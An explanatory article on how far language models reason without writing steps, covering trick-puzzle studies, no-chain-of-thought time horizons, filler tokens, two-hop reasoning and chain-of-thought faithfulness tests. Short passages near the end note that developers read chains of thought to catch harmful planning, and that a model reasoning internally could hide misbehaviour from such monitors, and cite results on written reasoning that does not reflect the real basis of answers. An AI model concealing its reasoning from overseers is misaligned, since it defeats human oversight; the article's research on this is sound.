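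Eight models, including o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, produced 256 questions on their first attempt, of which 59 (23%) were valid. The models then explained what had gone wrong, wrote advice for themselves and tried again, which raised the average to 44%. Second attempts that failed did so for the same reason as the first 85% of the time, compared with about 75% expected by chance. Reasoning models gained no more from the second attempt than the others.

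In one session, o4-mini proposed the lily pad puzzle. In its reasoning, it wrote that it must not copy CRT items, then claimed that this puzzle wasn't one. After being told the question had failed, it defended its choice and submitted the same puzzle again.

Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the models' written reflection doesn't reliably control what they do next. The copying is more relevant to the exposure explanation, because it suggests that these puzzles are so prominent in what the models have learned that the models repeat them even when told not to. But inventing a good trick question is much harder than answering one, and many people who can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle would struggle to write another. The marking was also strict, since three language models judged every question and a single objection was enough to fail it. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with those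 of human markers (κ = 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

### How well does exposure fit ChatGPT?

The altered puzzles show that models often rely on a familiar template. A model that immediately gives a memorised answer appears to have good intuition, and one that writes out the steps of a memorised solution appears to deliberate. Earlier exposure to the puzzles could therefore have produced ChatGPT's worked solutions as well as its correct immediate answers.

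It is harder to explain why the change came with ChatGPT. The original puzzles had been public since 2005, so text-davinci-003 had very probably seen them and their solutions too, yet it failed nearly all the new versions. Either ChatGPT saw many more such puzzles in its later training, or that training got it to apply a rule the older model had learned but didn't use. The second is plausible because text-davinci-003 improved quickly when its input included solved examples.

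ChatGPT-3.5's results on the machine puzzles are evidence against the first possibility. These puzzles have the easiest rule of the three types, so training on CRT puzzles in general should have made the model good at them, but it failed most of them with or without written steps. Exposure fits ChatGPT-4's results better, because it did well on every type.

This explanation fits the semantic illusions worst, because they share no such rule. Practice could have taught ChatGPT to look for mistakes in questions, but ChatGPT would still have needed to know the relevant fact and notice that the question contradicted it.

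## How much can newer models work out without writing anything down?

Newer models can immediately answer thousands of varied questions, some of which take a person several minutes. A model can answer a new version of the bat-and-ball puzzle immediately if it knows the puzzle's pattern, but knowing patterns is a less convincing explanation for immediate answers to so many different questions. There are still limits to how much any of these models can work out before the first word of an answer.

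### What fits into one forward pass

Each layer of a network can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a calculation step that needs another step's result has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* gives a figure of about 400 operations in a row for GPT-3.

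A long calculation doesn't always need a long chain of steps. A person adding eight numbers does seven additions in turn. A network can add four pairs at the same time, then combine the four sums into two and the two into one, which takes three rounds. Doubling the list to 16 numbers adds only one more round. Other calculations don't seem to allow this. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by some fixed number, and repeating the process on the remainder. With suitably chosen large numbers, nobody knows how to get the result without doing every squaring in turn.

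Computer scientists describe the limit using circuits, which are networks of simple yes-or-no operations. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows how this limit applies to transformers, the type of network behind all the models discussed here. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input is. If it writes T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T operations can solve. Each written token goes back in at the first layer, so the chain of dependent operations can grow for as long as the model keeps writing.

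*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that, in theory, writing out steps helps a model only a little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, which would mean around ten steps for an input of 1,000 tokens. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve many more sequential problems. Extra layers also help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a network whose number of layers grows slowly with the input's length can probably solve problems that are out of reach with a fixed number of layers, while widening the layers instead would take an impractical amount of width.

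These results describe what happens as inputs get longer without end, so they don't rule out an immediate answer to any particular short puzzle. Even a two-layer network can learn to multiply four-digit numbers without writing steps, so the CRT puzzles are well within the limit, and text-davinci-003 can't have failed them because it had too few layers.

Older models also lost accuracy quickly as chains of operations got longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites 2021 results for Codex, an OpenAI programming model, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each additional operation. At a factor of 2.5, a model that solved 80% of the tasks with one operation would solve 13% of those with three. The article attributes this to the limits of a single forward pass. But small errors accumulating from step to step would produce a similar decline, so the decline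 doesn't prove that Codex had run out of layers.

### Answering through the choice of language

Hagendorff and Fabi (2025), in *Beyond Chains of Thought*, devised a test in which a model cannot write out any steps before answering. Each question combines a small problem with an unrelated task. In one question, the model must do the task in another language, such as German, if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The language of the reply shows the model's solution, and the model has to choose that language with its first word.

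The test has 4,000 questions from eight areas, including arithmetic, cause and effect, and what other people believe. The question is always in English and the correct reply is always in another language. Hagendorff and Fabi left out reasoning models, most of which could have chosen the language in a hidden chain of thought. They tested 18 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21.7%, and GPT-4.5 scored highest, at about 75%. Newer or larger models did not always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 54.2%, less than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet (61.4%), and the largest Llama 3.1 model did no better than one about a sixth of its size.

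GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below the 50% it would have got by choosing between the languages at random. Its score probably reflects a strong habit of answering English questions in English more than its reasoning ability. If so, part of GPT-4.5's lead could come from following an unusual instruction better.

As a control, Hagendorff and Fabi reversed 800 of the questions so that answering in English was correct. The models averaged 86.5% on these. If a cue in the wording had been making the models switch languages, they should have done badly here, so Hagendorff and Fabi think shortcuts were unlikely to be a major factor.

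On its own, the control is less convincing than it sounds, because a model that always replied in English would score 100% on it. But the two tests together rule out that the models ignored the problems. A model that ignored them and replied in English with probability q would score 1 − q on the original questions and q on the reversed ones, so its two scores would add up to 100%. At least eight of the models scored between 54% and 75% on the original questions. If those eight had all ignored the problems, they would have averaged only 36% on the reversed questions, and the overall average couldn't have exceeded 72% even if the other ten had scored perfectly.

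Another version asked whether a sum was equal to a stated result, and the sums became steadily larger. GPT-4.5 averaged 95.4% and lost only 5.9 points as the questions got harder. The much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 85.8%, which made the researchers suspect that it was using a shortcut. A model could get every question right by always choosing the language for a wrong result, because the stated result was always wrong. A rough estimate would also work, because the stated result was about 20% too high or too low. Hagendorff and Fabi say they can't reliably tell when a model stops reasoning and starts to rely on such rules of thumb.

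### Measuring immediate answers in human time

A score on one test doesn't show how hard the problems are, so some researchers compare models with people using a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model gets right half the time when it must answer at once. A model with a three-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that take a person three minutes, though the model itself may need only a second.

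Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes on maths in December 2025. The test used 907 mostly easy competition problems and started the model's reply with "Answer:" to make it give the result first. The minutes refer to how long a person would need, but nobody timed any students. Opus 4.5 itself, given time to think, estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME competition.

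The problems came mainly from less prominent sources, such as Hungarian school competitions, because Opus 4.5 had probably memorised many of the answers to well-known sets such as past AIME papers. When it answered those immediately, it got 80% to 90% right and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, whereas a model that was calculating should do worse on hard problems. On the less familiar problems, its accuracy fell smoothly as the difficulty rose.

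*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, applied the same idea to a wide range of tasks. It estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 3.0 minutes, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Its median forecast was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

OpenAI's next flagship model seems to have got there within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from September 2026, estimates that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. On competition maths, the institute measured 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of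 the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

The follow-up compares Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of correct immediate answers on some of them.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
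| Harder abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Following a chain of links (n-hop lookup) | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Some of the largest gains were on tasks with several steps that depend on one another, such as following a chain of up to ten links. Sudoku and KenKen, where one entry restricts many others, remained hard. For comparison, Deng and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could immediately answer 44% of the problems in GSM8K, a test much like GSM1k.

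### Why Astra's horizon is so uncertain

Astra is too good for most of the questions. It got at least 98% right on ten of the sets, and the collection has few tasks that take people many hours. This matters because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s).

Here h is the horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On the 31 sets that require only a short answer, the best fit is a very flat curve, with h = 150 minutes and s = 0.28.

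To correct for the missing long tasks, the follow-up adds ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumes that Astra would get all of them wrong. The horizon then drops to 18.7 minutes, with s = 0.55. Adding the imaginary problems changes the predicted success rate only from 80% to 84% on a one-minute task, but from 52% to 26% on a two-hour task. The real questions therefore provide a fair amount of information about short tasks and very little about the task length at which success falls to one half.

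Other reasonable choices change the result a lot. Leaving out the sets Astra has nearly mastered gives 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it removes the model's best results. Adding only three imaginary sets, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gives 43 minutes. A commenter objected that nothing in the data justified the imaginary failures. The reply was that Astra already fails many short puzzles, such as KenKen, so it would surely fail much longer ones. That seems right, but it doesn't determine how many such puzzles a fair test should contain.

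A horizon also describes success only half of the time, which is a low standard. With the imaginary sets included, Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks up to about a minute and a half long. The horizon also varies widely by subject. Among the 16 sets that allow a usable estimate of their own, it ranges from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from a record of another model's actions.

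The test conditions differed slightly between the two models. The testers could switch off GPT-5.5's reasoning, but for Astra they used a low effort setting and a stricter instruction to give the answer as the very first token. They found no hidden reasoning in Astra's responses, but the stricter instruction may have produced better immediate answers than the old one would have.

### Has the forward pass become deeper?

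In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. Astra may therefore be able to work out more without writing anything down, because more dependent steps fit into one forward pass.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a reply in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Running 32 layers twice gives the same depth as running 64 layers once, so on this account Astra is not extraordinarily deep.

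A modest increase could still matter. The post cites an estimate from the research on time horizons that a model's horizon doubles whenever its number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. Twice the depth would then multiply the horizon by about six, because

log 2 / log 1.3 ≈ 2.6 and 2^2.6 ≈ 6.

Extra depth could account for much of the 8.6-fold jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in the UK institute's figures if Sol was much shallower. However, the exact depths aren't public, and the post's writer has little confidence in the factor of 1.3. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Better training could have improved Astra just as much by letting it use the same number of stages more efficiently.

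### Extra computation from meaningless text

A model can sometimes give a better immediate answer if the question ends with filler tokens, text that has nothing to do with the problem. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after each problem raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the 907 competition maths problems from 45% to 51%. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well, and so did repeating the problem five times.

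Filler more likely helps by giving the network more room to compute than by signalling that somebody wants a careful answer. The effect was about the same when the instructions described the filler numbers as a distraction that would help the model forget the problem. The network processes every token in the input, so each number provides another position where its layers can work on part of the problem, and later positions can use the results.

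Filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't let it do more steps in sequence. If layer 20 produces a result at a filler token, only layers 21 and above can use that result at later positions. When the model writes a step down, it can process the written token from the first layer up. Filler should therefore help most with work that the network can divide into parallel parts.

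Before 2024, language models did not benefit from filler text unless researchers had trained them to use it. Claude 3 Opus was the first model to get measurably better at maths when the problem was repeated. For models that do benefit, filler and repetition lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 1.3.

The follow-up on Astra found a larger effect on competition maths, where counting to 500 raised accuracy by 12.4 points from 77.1%. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was 3.7 points. On a numerical test about scheming, though, just ten filler tokens lowered Astra's accuracy by about 14 points, and nobody seems to have explained why.

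These experiments show that extra computation can improve an answer even when the model writes nothing useful. Extra computation could also explain some of the benefit of a written chain of thought, though probably only a small part, judging by Opus 4.5. On the same competition problems, filler raised its accuracy by about 6 points, while up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning doubled it to 90.6%.

### Combining two facts

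Models are often worse at connecting facts than at recalling each one. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model needs her birth year, 1984, and then the host of the 1984 Games, the United States. The year links the two facts but appears in neither the question nor the answer. Researchers call connecting two facts in this way two-hop reasoning.

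A correct answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out that the training text may often have mentioned Johansson and the United States together. A model could also guess the United States because it is a common answer. To avoid such shortcuts, the researchers excluded questions in which the first name and the answer might have appeared together in training.

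Invented facts provide a stricter test, because a model can't have seen them combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments that fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. Without writing anything down, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So they could make two hops internally, at least under some conditions. Perhaps a few rounds of fine-tuning don't store a fact in a form that the network can use for both hops.

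When models fail, they often seem to do so after the first hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which models retrieved the linking fact correctly, but their later layers failed to use it. In earlier experiments, evidence for the first hop grew clearly stronger with model size, but evidence for the second did not.

The order of the layers may contribute. If a network stores the Olympic hosts mainly in its early layers and works out the birth year in the middle ones, the year becomes available too late for the lookup. A written chain of thought avoids this problem because the model writes down "1984" and starts again from the first layer. But models don't always go through the facts in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) describes a model recalling the later fact directly, an effect it compares to intuition.

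Two-hop questions can be hard even when every fact is in the question. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave newly trained base models the birth years of three people, told them that three others were each born in the same year as one of those people, and asked for the birth year of one of the others. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, did better, at about 50%. That advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

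Astra, a large commercial model, got further than this, with a perfect score on chains of up to ten links. However, the two results come from different tasks, and Astra had much more training of every kind. The links were also given in the question, so the score is weak evidence of how well Astra can connect facts from memory.

### Intermediate steps inside the network

If a model works something out before it answers, its activations should contain intermediate results, and changing those results should change the answer. Researchers have found both in a few simple cases.

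Suppose a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied questions of this type in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Later research on the same task found small groups of neurons, the individual units of a network, that handle particular steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons could change the model's final answer. This is much better evidence of the intermediate step than a correct answer alone, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't depend on the state.

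There is similar evidence for arithmetic. Hagendorff and Fabi describe a finding by Lindsey and colleagues that a model adds numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit exactly. For 36 + 59, an estimate in the low to mid nineties and a last digit of 5 would be enough to give 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, which is shaped like a spiral staircase. A point's height can show roughly how large the number is, and its angle can show a remainder. If one full turn corresponds to ten, then 7, 17 and 27 lie directly above one another. The models add two numbers by combining their helices, which works like moving the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, moving the hand forward 8 hours from 7 brings it to 5, the last digit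 of 15.

This doesn't look much like the method taught in school, so a model may solve a problem internally in a way that its written explanation wouldn't reveal. These findings also don't come close to explaining how Astra solves a competition problem in one pass. The cases researchers have traced take one or two steps, and most come from models much smaller than the best ones of 2026.

### What writing still adds

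Newer models give better immediate answers, but they still need written reasoning for some problems. Opus 4.5 solved twice as many competition problems with a chain of thought as without one. Astra needs fewer written steps than earlier models, but OpenAI still found maths problems that take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Models have therefore become better at answering immediately while also reasoning more by default, and a newer model's success on a hard problem may depend on both.

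This also makes it harder to tell from an ordinary response how much the written steps contributed. If Astra writes three lines of working before answering a school problem, it could very probably have given the same answer without them. Similarly, ChatGPT-3.5's average score on the trick puzzles in 2023 hardly changed when it answered without an explanation. The range of problems on which this can happen has changed since then.

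Developers also read chains of thought to check whether a model is planning something harmful, and they have less to read when the model can work out more without writing. OpenAI says Astra's ability to reason without writing could let it carry out more complex misbehaviour without putting it into words.

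## Which tests can tell default reasoning from better intuition?

The CRT results allow a rough estimate of how much written reasoning contributed to the improvement between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-4. Besides testing both models normally, Hagendorff and colleagues told the older one to use algebra and the newer one not to explain its answers, so each model has a score with and without written steps.

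| | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 28% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 88% | 95% |

The gain from 5% to 95% is 90 percentage points, and there are two ways to divide it. Changing the model first and then adding steps gives

(88 − 5) + (95 − 88) = 83 + 7.

Adding steps to the older model first and then changing the model gives

(28 − 5) + (95 − 28) = 23 + 67.

Preventing ChatGPT-4 from writing out steps lowers its score by 7 points, while requiring text-davinci-003 to write them out raises its score by 23. Both figures are correct measures of the effect of written steps, but they come from different models and different tests.

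The order matters because the two changes overlap. If their effects simply added up, ChatGPT-4 with steps would score 5 + 83 + 23 = 111%, which is impossible. The real score is 16 points lower, and statisticians call this difference the interaction:

95 − 88 − 28 + 5 = −16.

Steps probably add less to ChatGPT-4's score because it immediately solves many of the puzzles that text-davinci-003 could solve only with algebra. ChatGPT-4 had only 12 points left to gain, and steps added 7 of them (58%), whereas they added only 23 of a possible 95 (24%) for text-davinci-003. The smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that steps work less well in the newer model.

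The share of the gain due to steps also depends on the type of puzzle. By the same calculation, and depending on the order used, steps account for 16 or 42 of the 100 points gained on the bat-and-ball puzzles, 6 or 24 of 84 on the machine puzzles, and 0 or 4 of 88 on the doubling puzzles. The change of model accounts for more than half of the gain on every type in either order.

The 28% is the least reliable number in the table. Training had taught ChatGPT-4 when and how to write out steps, while text-davinci-003 was following an instruction that also hinted at the method. The two cells for answers with steps are also not quite equivalent, because text-davinci-003 wrote steps for every puzzle and ChatGPT-4 did so for about 85%.

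This calculation cannot separate better intuition from exposure, because either would make immediate answers more accurate. The 67 to 83 points that steps don't explain are the combined effect of the two.

### Forbidding explanations

The simplest test is to ask the same questions with and without an instruction not to explain. Without explanations, a model's accuracy should fall towards the older model's level if its success comes from default reasoning, but hardly change if it comes from better intuition or exposure. The result depends on the task. ChatGPT-4 lost seven points on the trick puzzles, but ChatGPT lost 32 on school maths when given a cue to state the answer.

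An average score can stay the same even when reasoning steps have large effects. If the steps correct ten answers out of a hundred and make ten others wrong, the score doesn't change, although twenty answers depended on the steps. ChatGPT-3.5's results on the different puzzle types showed this pattern.

Thinking also helps newer models on some tasks and hurts them on others. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compares models with thinking on and off on small tasks with letters, such as recognising palindromes. Thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at some of them and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B, which already scored almost perfectly on several. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of trick questions, extended thinking helped where the answer depended on social context. It sometimes hurt on questions about physics or the scope of a phrase, because the model replaced a correct first answer with a wrong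 one. Researchers should therefore report how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, as well as the average.

The instruction may also fail to prevent step-by-step reasoning, because a model can leave the steps out of its visible answer and write them in a hidden thinking block or a tool call. Or it may change more than the steps. The CRT study's instruction asked for the shortest possible answer and gave "$2" and "1 week" as examples, so it also showed the models what an answer should look like. An instruction like this would be unfair for the semantic illusions, where a correct answer usually needs a few words to point out the mistake.

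### Writing the beginning of the answer

A model told not to explain its answer may do so anyway. Researchers can prevent this by writing the start of the response themselves. If the response already begins "The ball costs $", the model has to continue with a price. As in the test without explanations, a large drop in accuracy would point to default reasoning.

The opposite version would test whether an older model lacked the ability to reason step by step or only the habit. The researcher would start the model's response with "Let x be the price of the ball" and let the model finish it. If the model then solved puzzles it normally fails, it already had the ability but rarely started reasoning on its own.

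The amount of text the researcher writes matters. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model based on Qwen a ready-made thinking block containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." With a limit of 700 tokens per answer, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 28.9% when it did its own thinking.

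The experiment shows that the model can often do without its thinking block, but this is weak evidence of good intuition, because the model still wrote out a solution after the ready-made block. The 700-token limit also put normal thinking at a disadvantage, because the software made the model give a final answer when it reached the limit, even if it was still thinking. Without a limit, skipping the thinking block worked just as well on two sets of formal proofs, but generally lowered accuracy on the other benchmarks when the model had one attempt.

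Choosing only the first word may change even less. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes forcing two versions of Gemma4-31B to begin their answers to school maths problems with different words. The base model solved 70.0% of the problems when it started with its most probable word and 55.3% when it started with its twentieth most probable. The version trained to follow instructions gave its most probable first word a probability of 99.5%, but did about equally well with any of the others. Presumably it wrote out a solution whichever word came first. To test a modern chat model's intuition, the researcher therefore has to write the response up to the answer.

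Even then, the model has to continue a sentence it might never have started, which could lower its score for reasons unrelated to intuition. Outsiders also can't use this method on every model; Ma and colleagues couldn't use it on closed ones.

### Reading the probabilities

An answer shows only which option the model found most likely. Researchers who can see the probabilities can also measure how close the model came to choosing another one. For the bat-and-ball puzzle, the useful number is

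L = ln p(5 cents) − ln p(10 cents).

L is positive if the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the intuitive error, and negative if it assigns a lower one. Suppose a model assigns 5% to the right answer and 80% to the error, so L = −2.8. After more training it assigns them 30% and 50%, so L = −0.5. The model still answers "10 cents" at temperature 0, but its intuition has improved a great deal.

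*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to study how 41 open models handle false beliefs. For each of 192 short passages, it compares the probabilities each model assigns to two places where an object might be, such as "box" and "basket". The same procedure would work for comparing a right answer with an intuitive error.

If ChatGPT had better intuition, L should have risen from text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT, even on unfamiliar types of puzzle. If the cause was exposure, L should have risen only on familiar types. If default reasoning explained the whole change, L should have stayed the same, and ChatGPT should have been more likely to begin its answers with words such as "Let" or "First". The method can measure the habit of reasoning separately from the quality of the intuition.

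However, chat models rarely begin with the bare answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and that these probabilities depend more on the format of the question than the written answers do. In *Look at the Text* (2024), the first token matched the written answer well in only one of the models tested. If a model would normally start with "The ball", the probabilities of "5" and "10" as its first word describe responses it would almost never give. Researchers can reduce this problem by supplying the response up to the price and measuring the probabilities of what comes next.

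Multiple-choice letters cause another difficulty, because a model may favour one letter whatever the question. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question. They first measured the probability of each letter when all four options were the same. Then they asked the real questions and compared how often the model chose each letter with those probabilities.

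These starting probabilities explained 68% of the variation in the model's choices without written reasoning and 93% with it. Written reasoning made the model choose C almost every time and never D. Moore and colleagues suspect that the model settled on an answer early and then used its reasoning to justify it. This is possible, but each correlation covered only four letters within one subject, and, oddly, the model generally chose a letter more often when its starting probability was lower. The experiment is still a good reason to use actual prices for the CRT instead of letters.

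### Adding steps that depend on each other

Longer puzzles can show whether a direct answer came from a calculation. Suppose the bat-and-ball puzzle also includes a glove that costs three times as much as the ball and a cap that costs 20 cents more than the glove. The ball costs 5 cents, the glove 15 and the cap 35. Each new item adds a calculation that depends on the previous result.

If a model succeeds because it reasons by default, its direct answers should fail on puzzles that need more than a step or two, while its answers with written steps should stay accurate on much longer puzzles. If it succeeds because it has better intuition, its direct answers should stay accurate for more steps than those of older models. If it succeeds because it saw similar puzzles in training, its accuracy should drop suddenly once a puzzle departs from the familiar pattern, even if the extra calculation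 is easy.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran a version of this test on Anthropic models of different sizes. The models added 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers with and without a chain of thought, and the researchers measured how often the two answers matched. The answers matched more often in larger models and on easier sums. One would expect this if larger models could do more of the addition internally.

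A longer sum doesn't add as many dependent steps as it seems to, because a network can add several pairs of numbers at the same time. Longer problems also have more text and often larger numbers, which could lower accuracy. A good control would have the same number of calculations, none of which depends on another. Comparing answers has a separate problem, since two answers can match and both be wrong.

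### Finding the stage of training responsible

If researchers have copies of a model saved after each stage of training, they can apply the calculation used for text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT-4 to each pair of consecutive copies. For each copy, they need to measure how often it writes out steps when given only the question, how accurate it is in that condition, and how accurate it is when it must answer immediately.

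Suppose supervised fine-tuning raises the share of answers with steps from 5% to 90%, and accuracy under normal prompting from 20% to 70%, but accuracy stays at 20% when the model must answer directly. Default reasoning would explain that gain. If RLHF then raises direct-answer accuracy to 60%, either the model's intuition has improved or it has learned the pattern of the test questions. The same model could therefore improve for different reasons at different stages of training.

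The Gemma experiment is a small comparison of this kind. It shows that training after the base stage made the model's first word much more predictable, but not which part of that training did so. Comparing copies of the model from every training stage would narrow this down, although one stage can still combine several changes. For instance, new example answers may both teach a model to write out steps and contain more maths. Base models are also hard to compare with chat models because they may need extra formatting before they answer.

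Retraining could show more directly which examples mattered. The researcher would fine-tune four copies of the same base model:

- one on all the data
- one on the same questions and answers, but without the worked steps
- one without any puzzles that resemble the CRT
- one with the same amount of randomly chosen text removed, as a control

If newer models do better because they reason by default, the copy trained without worked steps should rarely write them and should lose most of its accuracy. If they do better because they saw similar puzzles in training, the copy trained without those puzzles should lose accuracy on the CRT but not on other maths. If their intuition improved for some other reason, neither change should have much effect on direct answers.

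Worked steps in training data can also teach a model to calculate without writing the steps out. Removing them from training might then make the model's direct answers worse. In that case, the same data would have taught the model to reason by default and improved its intuition, so it would make little sense to ask which of the two caused the gain.

Removing all the data is also hard. Textbooks and websites in the base training contain worked solutions, so the researcher would have to filter that text too and repeat the part of training that uses the most compute. The fine-tuning experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, in which a model trained only on answers without thinking wrote much shorter solutions, is similar to this design but takes less compute.

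### Do the written steps do any work?

A model's answer can be fixed before it writes out any steps. Researchers can check this by changing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose ChatGPT has written 2x = 10 for the bat-and-ball puzzle, and a researcher changes the 10 to 12. If the model now answers 6 cents, it is using the equation, but if it still answers 5, the equation was probably only an explanation of an answer that was already fixed.

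In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model, trained with RLHF, by cutting short its chains of thought on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences, and the researchers asked for an answer with no chain and then after each sentence. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got about 96% of the easiest set right without a chain of thought, and adding one raised its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

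They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. One problem asked for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. Across the eight sets, inserted mistakes changed answers most on AQuA and least on the easiest science questions, as cutting had done.

Two other changes tested whether the content of the steps mattered. Rewording the chain hardly affected accuracy, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact phrasing. Replacing it with rows of dots removed the benefit, which suggests that extra computation alone wasn't enough for this model. (Some recent models do gain from meaningless text.)

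Steps that change an answer don't necessarily improve it. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain of thought influenced the answers more than on any other set except AQuA, but it raised accuracy by only one percentage point. On seven of the eight sets, the steps changed the largest model's answers less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model, probably because the largest model could answer more of the questions without them.

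Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of single steps more finely. They changed one step, for example from 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They then measured how far the right answer was ahead of the best wrong one, using the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. If M is this lead, their measure is

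100 × (M before − M after) / |M before|.

A score of 100 means the damage removed the right answer's whole lead, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative score means it increased the lead.

On GSM8K, the average score was 96.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma 2 9B, so all three depended on their steps for school maths. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84.3 and Llama 20.6. Gemma scored −52.5, although it got 99% of the puzzles right. Its written reasoning seems to have interfered with answers it could already give.

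Ye and colleagues also report that the influence of the steps peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and then falls. Their detailed results are less uniform, with the peak at step 5 or 6 of 8 on GSM8K but at the last step for two of the three models on PrOntoQA. They also point out a weakness of deleting the rest of the chain, which is that a step may seem unimportant only because the steps before it were enough to reach the answer. They used 100 examples per task and fairly small models.

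Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a more basic problem with damaging reasoning steps. Many chains of thought end with a sentence that states the answer, and a model may copy it. In one test, damaging the last third of each chain lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed only the answer sentence, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by 4 points, from 96% to 92%.

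In another test, the reasoning was correct but the last sentence gave a wrong answer. Models with 7 billion parameters almost always got these questions wrong. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong sentence 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. Garcia found that fewer than 5% of answers were settled early while the models were writing, so the steps may have been useful then, even though the models later copied the last line. He recommends testing the model on the question alone, looking at where each chain states its answer, and damaging every part of the chain. His results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

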